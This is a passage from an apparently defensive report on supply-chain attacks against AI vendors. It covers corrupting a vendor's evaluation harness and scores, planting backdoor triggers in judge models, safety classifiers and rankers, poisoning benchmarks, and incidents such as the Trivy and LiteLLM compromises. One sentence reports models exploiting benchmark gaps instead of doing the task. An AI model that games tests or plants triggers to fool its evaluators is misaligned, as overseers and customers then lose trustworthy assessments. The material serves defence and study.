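Unlike an explanation, which covers one decision, the vendor's monthly test report covers the whole model. An attacker who can change how the vendor produces that report may not need to hide anything in the model.

### The parts of a test

Suppose the vendor tests each new loan model on 2,000 past loans. The evaluation harness runs the model on every loan, compares its predictions with the known outcomes and writes the percentage it got right to a score store, a database of test results for each version. A release script reads that score and publishes the model only if it is at least 90%. The assistant's answers have no single correct wording, so the vendor uses a judge model, a language model that reads and scores each answer.

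The July model gets 1,780 of 2,000 loans right, or 89%, and should fail. If an intruder changes the recorded outcomes of 40 loans that the model got wrong, the result rises to 91%. An intruder with access to the test harness could make it skip 60 of the 220 wrong predictions, which would raise the result to 91.8% (1,780 of 1,940). The model's signature stays valid in both cases because the model hasn't changed.

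Making a good model fail its tests can be just as useful to an attacker. If the August model removes a backdoor and the attacker gets it rejected, all 40 lenders keep using the version with the backdoor. An intruder can also use testing tools to get further into the vendor's systems, since a test harness has to read unreleased weights and often holds passwords.

| Part | How a bad model passes | How a good model fails | What else the attacker may reach |
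|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Changing outcomes to match its errors | Changing outcomes it predicted correctly | Later models, if the vendor trains on test items |
| Harness | Skipping cases it gets wrong | Feeding it damaged inputs | Unreleased weights and stored passwords |
| Judge model | Giving top marks to answers that contain a trigger | Giving them the lowest marks | Later models, if the vendor trains on the judge's marks |
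| Score store | Raising the stored result | Lowering it | Test history of every earlier version |
| Release decision | Lowering the threshold | Raising it | The download channel to all 40 lenders |

A test score can also be misleading when no attacker is involved. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of the logs from one security benchmark, a model succeeded by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task.

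### A judge model with a backdoor

Vendors use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive, but their scores can be unreliable even without an attack. *SECURITY IN LLM-AS-A-JUDGE* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the order of two answers may affect which one a judge model picks.

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. They fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 scored examples to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned some of the examples to link a trigger with the top score. They then trained a second model, representing the attacker's product, to include the trigger in every answer. A backdoor's trigger rarely appears in ordinary tests, but it appears throughout this one because the product's own answers contain it.

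The product's answers to 80 test questions were poor, averaging 1.6 to 1.7 when scored by GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that the researchers used as a separate judge. The table shows the average score from the researchers' own judge before and after they poisoned 10% of its training data.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Rare word as trigger | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
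|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web pages | The text of the examples | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Dishonest annotator | The text and the marks | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Someone with full access | The text, the marks and the choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

An attacker who only publishes web pages can't control what score the text will later get. To test that case, Tong and colleagues put the trigger only into examples that already had the top score. This partly worked with a rare word but not with the subtler triggers. The "20% score inflation" in their abstract appears to be the one-point rise the rare word produced on a five-point scale.

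In one experiment, poisoning 1% of the judge's training data, or 1,000 examples, more than tripled the average mark, from 1.4 to 4.6. The experiment assumed full access, which an attacker might gain by breaking into the judge's developer or by training a judge that a customer then downloads. The result does not show that an outsider could triple a score by publishing a few web pages.

The researchers also linked the trigger to the lowest mark, to make a competitor's product fail. With control of both the text and the marks, they pushed the average mark down to about 1.0. But the answers had averaged only 1.3 to 1.6 before the attack, so it remains unclear whether a poisoned judge would fail a good model.

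Similar backdoors worked in two other kinds of judge. One was a safety classifier, which labels requests as safe or unsafe before a language model answers them. After the researchers poisoned 10% of its training data, it let through 82.9% of the unsafe requests that contained the trigger, up from 45.0% before the poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 92.7%. The abstract gives 89% for this attack and the case study 83.9%, but the results table supports 82.9%.

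The other was a document ranker, which orders search results before a language model reads them. With 20,000 of its 200,000 training passages poisoned, it ranked the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean ranker. A ranker like this would make it much easier to get a planted policy document selected from the lender's retrieval store.

As a repair, Tong and colleagues propose model merging, which averages the weights of two judges that developers fine-tuned from the same original model:

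merged weight = 0.5 × weight in judge A + 0.5 × weight in judge B

Judge A gave marks, while judge B picked the better of two answers. In the full-access attack with the rare word, merging the two judges cut the share of top marks from 93.8% to zero and the average mark from 4.90 to 1.62. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 54%. Tong and colleagues say merging diluted the backdoor, but both judges contained one, so it is a little surprising that it disappeared completely.

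Merging takes very little computing, but the developer needs a second judge built from the same original model. Merging did not help against the web-page attack, where the average mark stayed at about 2.3 and agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 55% to 35%.

### Benchmarks that reward poisoned data

A benchmark is a shared set of test questions that developers use to compare models. Many developers choose training data by whether it raises their models' benchmark scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* with data that both raises the score and plants a backdoor.

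The experiments covered 30 configurations, combining three tasks, two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and five scenarios. The tasks were answering multiple-choice exam questions (5% poisoning rate), judging whether tweets were positive or negative (10%), and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous (2%). The benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations, and the backdoors worked on 82.33% to 100% of new inputs that contained the trigger.

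| What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Rise in score, percentage points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That training data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test items | The test items themselves | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test items | Versions rewritten by a language model | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test items | Rewritten versions, minus those too similar to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
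| Training data and test items | The training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

Decontamination removes training examples that closely resemble test items, and is meant to keep them from inflating test scores. It hardly weakened the backdoors in these experiments.

Suppose the vendor buys three sets of financial questions, tries each, and keeps the one that raises the assistant's score most. If the poisoned set wins by one point, the vendor's normal selection procedure installs the backdoor. The poisoned examples don't have to improve the score. In the first row of the table, at least 90% of the training data was clean. Wu and colleagues measured the gain against a model that had not trained on this data, so a clean version of the data would presumably have produced a similar gain.

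An attacker who writes the test items can make a backdoor raise a model's score. If the attacker falsifies 5% of the answer key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model with the backdoor can score 100%. The backdoor doesn't raise scores in every task. With the harmless requests, it lowered scores by making models refuse, but the rest of the training raised them by more.

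Rewriting poisoned text removes some kinds of trigger but not others. Wu and colleagues had three commercial language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions. Rare strings disappeared, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of examples. An unusual format for the answer labels survived every time, and a trigger based on the question's topic survived in more than 99% of examples, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic. This supports the concern that rewriting, which Halloran and Bhatt proposed as a defence, fails to remove a trigger that is part of the text's meaning.

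Two common filters also failed. The first flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. At a setting that wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the other poison. The second flags examples whose answers a partly trained model still predicts badly. On two of the tasks, it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one, presumably because the model had learned the backdoor so quickly. A filter that flagged the *best*-predicted answers would have separated the two groups perfectly on those tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest reversing the filters but did not test whether this works in general. Doing so could discard many easy, harmless examples.

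The researchers ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether developers would adopt the data. The attack was also much weaker in preference training, where it succeeded at most 30% of the time. They cite a related attack by Roesner and Kohno that doesn't change the model's weights. It targeted coding agents that modify their own instructions and tools, and poisoned benchmarks led these agents to write vulnerable code.

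### Security flaws in testing software

Testing tools have the same kinds of security flaws as other software. Public records list each flaw's type and usually a severity score from 0 to 10.

MLflow is widely used open-source software that stores experiment results and tracks which model version is in use. In version 3.9.0 and earlier, anyone on the network could use some of its functions even when password protection was on. *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, rates this flaw 8.6. Outsiders could start and cancel jobs, read their results and insert false traces. Traces record what an AI application did at each step, and development teams use them to judge whether it works properly, so false ones could make a bad application look sound. Version 3.10.0 fixes the flaw.

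Attackers have used this flaw against real servers. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* that the flaw was repaired in February 2026, publicly recorded in May and first attacked on 20 July. Over 17 days, CrowdSec recorded 352 attack signals from 129 internet addresses. It classed 79% of the attempts as efforts to take over infrastructure, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. The attackers apparently wanted the machines and had little interest in the test results.

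Another MLflow flaw was a default password that gave outsiders administrator rights. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) lists version 3.16.1 as the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated the flaw 9.8 in February, while OSV's later *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives 7.3. Severity ratings depend partly on judgment, and a vendor that repairs only flaws rated above 9 would have repaired this one under INCIBE's rating but not under OSV's.

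Some evaluation tools ran text as code when they should only have read it. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in an Adversarial Robustness Toolbox function that tests how well models withstand attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Aikido (2025) found a similar flaw in promptflow-evals, a package for evaluating language-model applications. ByteDance's training library, verl, had another in its function for checking mathematical answers. OSV's *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026) says that an attack on verl would be difficult and that the developer did not respond to the report. Such a flaw is especially dangerous in a grader because the text it processes may come from the model under test.

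A flaw in the 0DIN AI Scanner, a safety-testing tool from Mozilla's AI security team, let any logged-in user run commands on the server. Security Point Break (2026) describes this flaw and mentions reports of real attacks. Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting promptfoo package* (2026) describes a less serious flaw in promptfoo, another testing tool, that exposed information.

| Tool | Affected versions | Severity | Version with the repair |
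|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN AI Scanner | 1.0.0 to 1.4.0 | 9.9 | 1.4.1 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Up to 1.20.1 | 9.8 | None listed |
| promptflow-evals | 0.3.0 to 0.3.4 | High | 0.3.5 |
| verl | Up to 0.7.1 | 5.6 | None listed |
| promptfoo | Before 0.119.11 | Medium | 0.119.11 |

Installing updates promptly closes known flaws, but an update can be malicious if attackers compromise the tool's developer, as happened with the security scanner Trivy.

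### Defences and their costs

The vendor can run the tested model on one machine and the scorer on another, and let only finished answers pass between them, so that the model's machine holds no correct answers, scores or passwords. This requires extra equipment, slows the tests, and is awkward for AI systems that need the internet or other software. Even specialists are still improving their arrangements. On 1 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remains. Separate machines do not protect against a judge with a backdoor, because the trigger arrives inside the answers.

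Signatures can protect both test data and results. A signed result should include the hashes of the model, the test data and the test harness, so that nobody can pass off one model's score as another's. A dishonest vendor can still sign a false result, and even an honest one has another key to guard and must sign the data again whenever it corrects a faulty test item.

Private test items are harder for an attacker to poison or prepare for. The lender could hold back 500 of the 5,000 loan records it sends the vendor each month and test new models on them. The vendor would lose a tenth of this lender's training data, and 500 loans would give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 500 loans typically varies by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the lender could easily miss a fall from 91% to 89%.

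Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test. Wu and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a mostly hidden mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its results on it, and Epoch later found errors in some of the questions.

Using several unrelated judges makes a backdoor in one of them less useful to an attacker. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, the poisoned judge gave an average of 4.9 to answers that GPT-4o-mini rated 1.6. If a third judge also gave 1.6, the average of the three would be 2.7, but the median would be 1.6. The judges should come from different developers, since two judges trained on the same marked examples may have the same backdoor.

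Using three judges takes about three times as much computing as using one, and judges often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. ScienceToStartup summarises a study of garak, NVIDIA's vulnerability scanner for language models, in which judges disagreed strongly in 22 of 25 attack categories. The choice of judge changed the reported vulnerability scores by up to 33%. Disagreement between two judges is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it isn't proof of tampering.

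People can also re-mark a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's marks. If the judge has inflated 5% of the marks, a sample of 60 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one inflated mark, and checking it takes ten hours at ten minutes per answer. If the judge has inflated only 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 answers and 500 hours. Checking only answers with high marks would reduce the work but miss good answers that the judge had marked down.

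### Known-bad models

The lender or the vendor can check the test itself by running it on models that should fail, such as one that approves every applicant, one that ignores existing debt, and one with damaged weights.

Suppose an attacker has corrupted the test so that it passes 30% of bad models. Each known-bad model then has a 30% chance of passing and revealing the problem. With five of them, the chance that at least one passes is

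1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Nine models raise the chance to 96%. These figures assume that the models pass or fail independently. Five copies of the same bad model would all get the same result, so the chance would stay at 30%.

Even a sound test may occasionally pass a bad model. If it does so 5% of the time, a vendor that checks the test with five known-bad models will get a false alarm in about 23% of rounds. Choosing models that fail by a wide margin makes false alarms less frequent. The vendor can also rerun last month's approved model on the same test data. If that model's score falls, someone may have changed the test to make good models fail.

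Running known-bad models through the test works best for detecting general corruption, such as a lowered threshold or a harness that skips errors. It would not reveal a backdoored judge that favours only one company's product, because the known-bad models' answers don't contain the trigger and the judge would mark them normally. An attacker who has compromised the harness and recognises the known-bad models can also let them fail as expected. These models should therefore have ordinary version numbers and enter the test at unpredictable times.

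Somebody could install a bad model by mistake if it is disguised as an ordinary release. The vendor should never sign these models with its release key, so that the lenders' software will not load them.

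## How standing connections between vendor and customer spread an attack

The vendor sends the lender test reports, monthly models and software updates over standing connections, and other connections carry the lender's data out. Each connection needs a permission, which determines how far an intruder at either end can get.

### What flows in each direction

An access token is a string of characters that a program uses like a password. In this example, the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so the lender gives the vendor a token that lets the assistant search the lender's policy documents.

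| Flow | Permission it needs | What an intruder at the vendor can reach | What an intruder at the lender can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In: model and software updates | The lender's servers install what the vendor publishes | The lender's decisions, and any data or passwords on those servers | A copy of the model |
| In: test results | The vendor's system writes to the lender's report folder | The risk committee's approval, through a false report | The same approval, at this lender only |
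| In: remote support | The vendor's engineers log in to the lender's servers | Everything the support account can open | The engineers' passwords, if they type or store them there |
| Out: repayment records and corrections | The lender's account writes to the vendor's database | Loan records from all 40 lenders | The next model, through false records |
| Out: logs | The lender's software sends its logs to the vendor | Whatever the logs contain | The vendor's view of how the system is working |
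| Out: access tokens | The vendor's software reads the lender's data | All the data the tokens open | Little that the intruder doesn't already have |

Logs can contain passwords. LiteLLM is open-source software that passes a company's requests on to more than 100 language models, so it handles the keys for many of them. In March 2026 its developers reported a flaw that could copy such keys into usage logs in readable form (LiteLLM, 2026).

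The 40 lenders have no direct connections to each other, but each is two steps from the other 39 through the vendor. An intruder who takes over one lender's record account can reach the rest through poisoned feedback records and the model trained on them. If the intruder captures a support engineer's password on that lender's server, and the same password works on the other lenders' servers, he can reach them the same day.

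The risk also grows with the number of customers. If each of 40 lenders has a 2% chance of losing control of its account in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Even a lender with excellent security is exposed if any of the other 39 loses control of its account.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

In March 2026, attackers used such connections to move from a security tool to a software developer and then to the developer's users. The tool was Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a program.

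The attack began in late February, according to the timeline from Aqua Security (2026). Attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub, a site where developers store and build software, and stole a token with broad rights. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. According to the public description of the flaw, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team also did not revoke all the old credentials at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials during the few days the replacement took.

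On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy on GitHub, to code that steals credentials. Anyone with sufficient rights can point a version tag at different code, as they can with a model's name on a registry. Developers who had asked for an old, trusted version therefore received the malicious one. Docker Hub, which hosts ready-to-run software packages called images, also had malicious copies for about 79 hours, based on the times in Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

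LiteLLM's build system ran the Trivy scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that let the attackers move from Trivy to LiteLLM. The build system downloaded Trivy without specifying an exact version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and kept permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM releases in that environment. The malicious scanner could therefore read the publishing keys, even though it didn't need them for scanning.

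On 24 March the attackers used what they had stolen to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they apparently uploaded the packages directly, bypassing the normal release process, and that the public source code was never altered. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that version 1.82.8 did this whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

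LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud-security company Wiz, puts it at nearly three hours, from roughly 8:30 to 11:25. Anyone who installed LiteLLM in that period without specifying a version could have received the malicious code, and so could people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically. SOCRadar (2026) lists the experiment-tracking software MLflow among the packages that could install it. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because that image specifies the exact version of everything it installs.

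The number of organisations that lost data is harder to establish. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain in the archive doesn't prove that the attackers entered its network, since the domain could come from a supplier's stored password. SOCRadar also reports that an August analysis puts the start of the exposure before the 40-minute window, so some of the data may come from earlier in the campaign.

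The first report to PyPI came from a user, the company FutureSearch. Its running log, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), records that the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots filled the page with spam. FutureSearch concluded that attackers very likely controlled the account. A customer who suspects an attack should therefore have a phone number for the vendor, because the attacker may be reading and answering the usual messages.

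### What fixed versions and short-lived keys would have prevented

Kiran Raj, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, told ITPro that security scanners attracted the attackers because developers run them automatically, often in the same place as their most valuable credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers also compromised KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx.

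If LiteLLM had specified the hash of a Trivy version it had already checked, its build system would have kept running that version. Specifying a version number would not have protected users of trivy-action, because the attackers had redirected the version numbers to malicious code.

Short-lived keys would also have helped. If the release step receives a publishing key that expires after 15 minutes and the scanning step receives none, a malicious scanner has no publishing key to steal. If it obtains one anyway, the attackers have only minutes to use it. This protection fails if the malicious code runs inside the release step.

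LiteLLM made both changes after March, along with several others. It separated the steps of its build system and began signing its Docker images. It also limited publishing to an account that worked only on one laptop in its office, according to *LiteLLM*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. Even so, on 21 October 2026 its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM put it.

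The company's first explanation of the October attack was partly wrong, and the company corrected it two days later. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the corrected version. On 27 May somebody posted on a public page a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, attackers used it to extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, and from there they obtained the tokens of two engineers.

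Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. IT-Administrator reports that the company did this to get bug fixes to customers every day. The attackers used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

Short-lived publishing keys did not stop the October attack, because the attackers controlled accounts that could order a release. A customer who checked the signature would have accepted the malicious version. Comparing the package with the public source code for 1.107.0 could have exposed the malware, because the source did not contain it. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. Automated build systems probably made many of them, so the count is a poor measure of the number of victims.

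### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

An attacker who holds a customer's access token doesn't need to send the customer anything malicious. Drift is a chat tool from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. It held tokens for businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records, so that it could save conversations in those records.

Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later said that intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June, and had then taken the tokens from Drift's cloud systems. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that connected Drift to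 Salesforce.

The attackers used valid tokens from an application the customers had approved, so they didn't have to break into Salesforce or the customers' own computers. Each customer had its own tokens, but Drift's systems held them all, so the attackers needed only one break-in to get them.

The LiteLLM and Drift attackers wanted credentials and data, and did not poison any model's weights. But similar access could have helped an attacker replace a model or, if a stolen token allowed writing as well as reading, plant a false policy in a retrieval store.

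### Limiting what each connection can do

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. The lender now uses one stored password both to send repayment records and to download models. It should use two separate accounts instead, one that can add records but not read or delete them, and one that can only download models. The assistant's token should only allow it to read the policy documents. The support account can stay switched off until one of the lender's employees turns it on for a few hours. This slows down repairs at night, because the employee may have to be woken first.

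The vendor should also issue separate credentials to each of its 40 customers. A password stolen from one lender then opens only that lender's account, and the vendor can revoke it without disconnecting the other 39. Separate credentials offer little protection if a thief finds all 40 sets stored together at the vendor, as the Drift attack showed. The lender can make a stolen token less useful by accepting it only from the vendor's known network addresses, but an intruder inside the vendor's systems would still get through.

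### An update gate that the customer controls

Automatic updates let the vendor decide when new code runs on the lender's computers. An update gate gives that decision back to the lender. A new version first goes to an isolated test machine, which has no real customer data, working passwords or internet connection. The lender checks the signature and the hash, then runs the new loan model on its own held-back loans. If a named employee approves the version, the lender copies it to its own storage, and its servers install software only from there.

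A credential stealer like the ones in the LiteLLM releases would find nothing useful on the test machine and have no way to send data out. But it might do nothing visible there, pass the tests and start stealing once the lender installs it on its real servers. The gate therefore works better with a waiting period, which gives other people time to discover the problem. Dholakia and Jaff included such a delay in LiteLLM's plans after the March attack.

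Waiting also delays security fixes. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's code for checking users' keys about 36 hours after LiteLLM disclosed it in April 2026. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours.

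| Event | Time | With a 24-hour wait | With a 72-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI, March | 40 minutes to 3 hours | The lender avoids them | The lender avoids them |
| Malicious LiteLLM version on PyPI, October | Under 2 hours | The lender avoids it | The lender avoids it |
| Malicious Trivy versions on Docker Hub | About 79 hours in all | Possibly too short | Possibly too short |
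| From disclosure of the LiteLLM flaw to its exploitation | About 36 hours | The lender installs the fix in time | The lender installs the fix too late |

Waiting a single day would have worked well in most of these cases, but four events are too few to establish a general rule. Waiting also depends on other customers installing the update first. If all 40 lenders wait a day, the update may be no better tested when they install it than when the vendor released it.

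Staying on an old version indefinitely is worse. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised affected users to return to a verified version, such as 1.82.6. That was sound advice at the time, but the flaw disclosed in April affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*. A company that had stayed on 1.82.6 would have been vulnerable to attack through that flaw, even though its version was free of the March malware.

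FutureSearch had a milder version of this problem. After discovering the malicious release in March, it began staying one or two LiteLLM versions behind. It later deployed a version with a billing fault that the developers had fixed three weeks earlier (FutureSearch, 2026).

The lender could let urgent security fixes through after a few hours and hold everything else for longer. But an attacker can label a malicious release an urgent fix, so the shorter procedure should still include the isolated test, a call to the vendor, and its own approval rule, written in advance. LiteLLM loosened its normal rule to release fixes faster, and the attackers exploited the looser rule.

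### Staged rollout

After an update passes the gate, the lender can give it a small share of the work before it takes over the rest. Suppose the July model is faulty and the lender finds out after two days:

- full release: 10,000 decisions a day × 2 days = 20,000 affected decisions
- a 5% stage: 10,000 × 0.05 × 2 days = 1,000 affected decisions

If all 40 lenders are of similar size and do the same, the totals are 800,000 and 40,000. The vendor could instead give the new model to two lenders for all their decisions. This also exposes 5% of the total, but those two lenders would bear all the harm.

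The calculation assumes that finding the fault takes two days either way. That is reasonable if the warning comes from the vendor, another lender or a complaint, but less so if the lender relies on its own statistics. Suppose the faulty model approves 57% of applicants instead of 60%. With 2,400 decisions, the approval rate typically varies by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,400), or 1 percentage point, so a drop of 3 points stands out. Collecting 2,400 decisions takes under six hours at full release and nearly five days at a 5% stage, but the same number of applicants gets the faulty model in both cases.

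For the loan model, the lender can avoid much of this by first running the new version alongside the old one. Both score the same applications, but only the old model makes decisions, and staff compare the two sets of scores. A drop in approvals would show up within hours without affecting any applicant. The 5% stage is then mainly for catching faults that appear only in real use.

Ordinary faults are probably a more common reason than attacks for staging an update, and some are hard to notice. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions returned correct answers but doubled or tripled some customers' daily costs. The fix came on 10 July, six days after the problem began. A company that tested these versions on 5% of its work would have contained the damage only if it was monitoring its costs. A fault in September crashed one customer's servers, but only when a language-model provider and a database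 both failed, so a short trial could easily have ended before the crash.

A staged rollout is also poor protection against a backdoor. If 10 applications contain the trigger over two days, the chance that at least one of them falls into a 5% stage is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attacker who knows about the stage can also wait until it ends. A staged rollout may not help at all against a credential stealer, because the program needs to run only once and a server that handles 5% of the applications may hold the same passwords as the others.

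### Disconnecting

If the vendor reports a break-in, the lender should be able to close every connection within minutes and continue making decisions. This requires an up-to-date list of all accounts, tokens and scheduled transfers that link the two companies, and an employee on duty with the authority to act. How soon the lender learns of the break-in may depend on the notification deadline in its contract.

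The loan model runs on the lender's own servers, so it should keep working with the last approved version. The nightly repayment records can be delayed. The assistant would stop, and loan officers would have to look up policies themselves. Only a rehearsal can confirm this. The first one might reveal that the scoring software won't start unless it can contact the vendor's licence server.

The rehearsal should include an attempt to log in with every credential the lender has just revoked. Trivy's developers believed they had replaced their credentials on 1 March, and LiteLLM's team had marked its master key for revocation in May. In both cases, a login attempt would have shown that the old credential still worked.

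In a real attack, the lender should revoke all the old credentials before it issues new ones, and create the new ones on a machine the attacker could not have reached. Otherwise an attacker with one working token may be able to steal the replacements, as may have happened with Trivy. Removing the malicious software is not enough. LiteLLM told users to treat every credential on affected systems as stolen. Revoking everything first keeps the connections down until the lender has finished, so it should rehearse the process to find out whether that takes an hour or three days.

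## What a vendor can promise and what a customer can verify

The lender's contract with the vendor largely determines how soon the lender hears about a break-in at the vendor and whether the lender still has an older model to go back to. A contract term protects the lender best if the lender can tell whether the vendor is keeping to it.

### Outcomes, actions and remedies

If the vendor offers a contract clause stating that the loan model is free of backdoors, there is no general way to check it. Existing detectors miss many backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some are infeasible to find. Even an honest vendor doesn't know whether the clause is true, because a backdoor could have come from one of its suppliers.

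The clause can still work as a kind of insurance, because the vendor owes compensation for a backdoor even if it took all reasonable care. But the lender has to discover the backdoor before it can claim, and a careless vendor may sign such a clause more readily than one that understands the risk.

Promises to take an action, keep a record or provide a remedy are easier to check. If the vendor promises to sign every file and then sends an unsigned one, the lender's software detects the missing signature within seconds.

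### Records of data and components

For data provenance, the vendor promises to record the origin and history of each piece of training data, though this doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. As evidence, it sends the lender a monthly summary to check against the lender's own ledger. The lender can't inspect the other 39 lenders' records, so an independent auditor has to sample those. For public data, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to record at least the source and the date of collection, so that they can tell whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

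An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, recommends that the list also include outside services and update mechanisms, and that vendors revise the list whenever they retrain the model or switch components. Standard formats for ordinary software lists are mature, but those for AI are still developing. According to the guide, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on AI lists in 2026.

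A vendor's list of components is most useful when a flaw becomes public. In March 2026, a customer with a complete list could have searched it for the two malicious LiteLLM versions instead of waiting for the vendor to investigate. If the list includes hashes, the customer can compare them with the files on its own servers, and an auditor can check the components that stay with the vendor. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and it may omit one that the vendor doesn't know about.

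The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that contracts restrict the use of a customer's data for training. The lender's vendor could promise to use repayment records only for the loan model, and never to train on policy documents or staff questions. This would also give an attacker fewer places to plant poisoned data. But training happens on the vendor's machines, so the main evidence is the vendor's training logs, which an auditor has to read. The lender can run one test itself by putting an invented phrase in a policy document and later asking a new version of the assistant to complete the phrase with document search switched off. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the vendor broke its promise. Language models don't memorise everything they train on, so a wrong answer would prove little.

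### Releases and older versions

The vendor can promise to sign every file it delivers, including the explanation tool, and the lender's software can check the signatures automatically. The UK code only requires developers to release hashes, which give weaker protection. Neither hashes nor signatures reveal poisoning that happened before they were created.

Another promise is to announce and describe each change in advance, though a vendor cannot announce a change that an intruder made without its knowledge. The UK code requires organisations that run AI systems to tell users before they update a model. It also recommends that developers offer previews and versioned connections, which let a customer stay on the old version while testing the new one. This matters most for the assistant, because the lender never holds its files. The code further recommends a log of changes to a system's standing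 instructions, which somebody altered in the Grok incident. If a model file's hash changes without notice, the lender can see that the vendor broke its promise. For the assistant, the lender has to rely on the log and on statistical tests of the answers.

For rollback, the vendor promises to keep signed older versions with the software they need, and to license the lender to run them. The lender can check this by switching to one of them in a rehearsal. Rollback is of little use if the attack began before the oldest version kept was made.

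### Testing, audit, incident notice and compensation

For independent testing, the vendor lets the lender, or a specialist the lender hires, run their own test data and explanation tool on the model. The results go straight to the lender, so a corrupted evaluation harness at the vendor can't change them, but the tests will still miss most backdoors.

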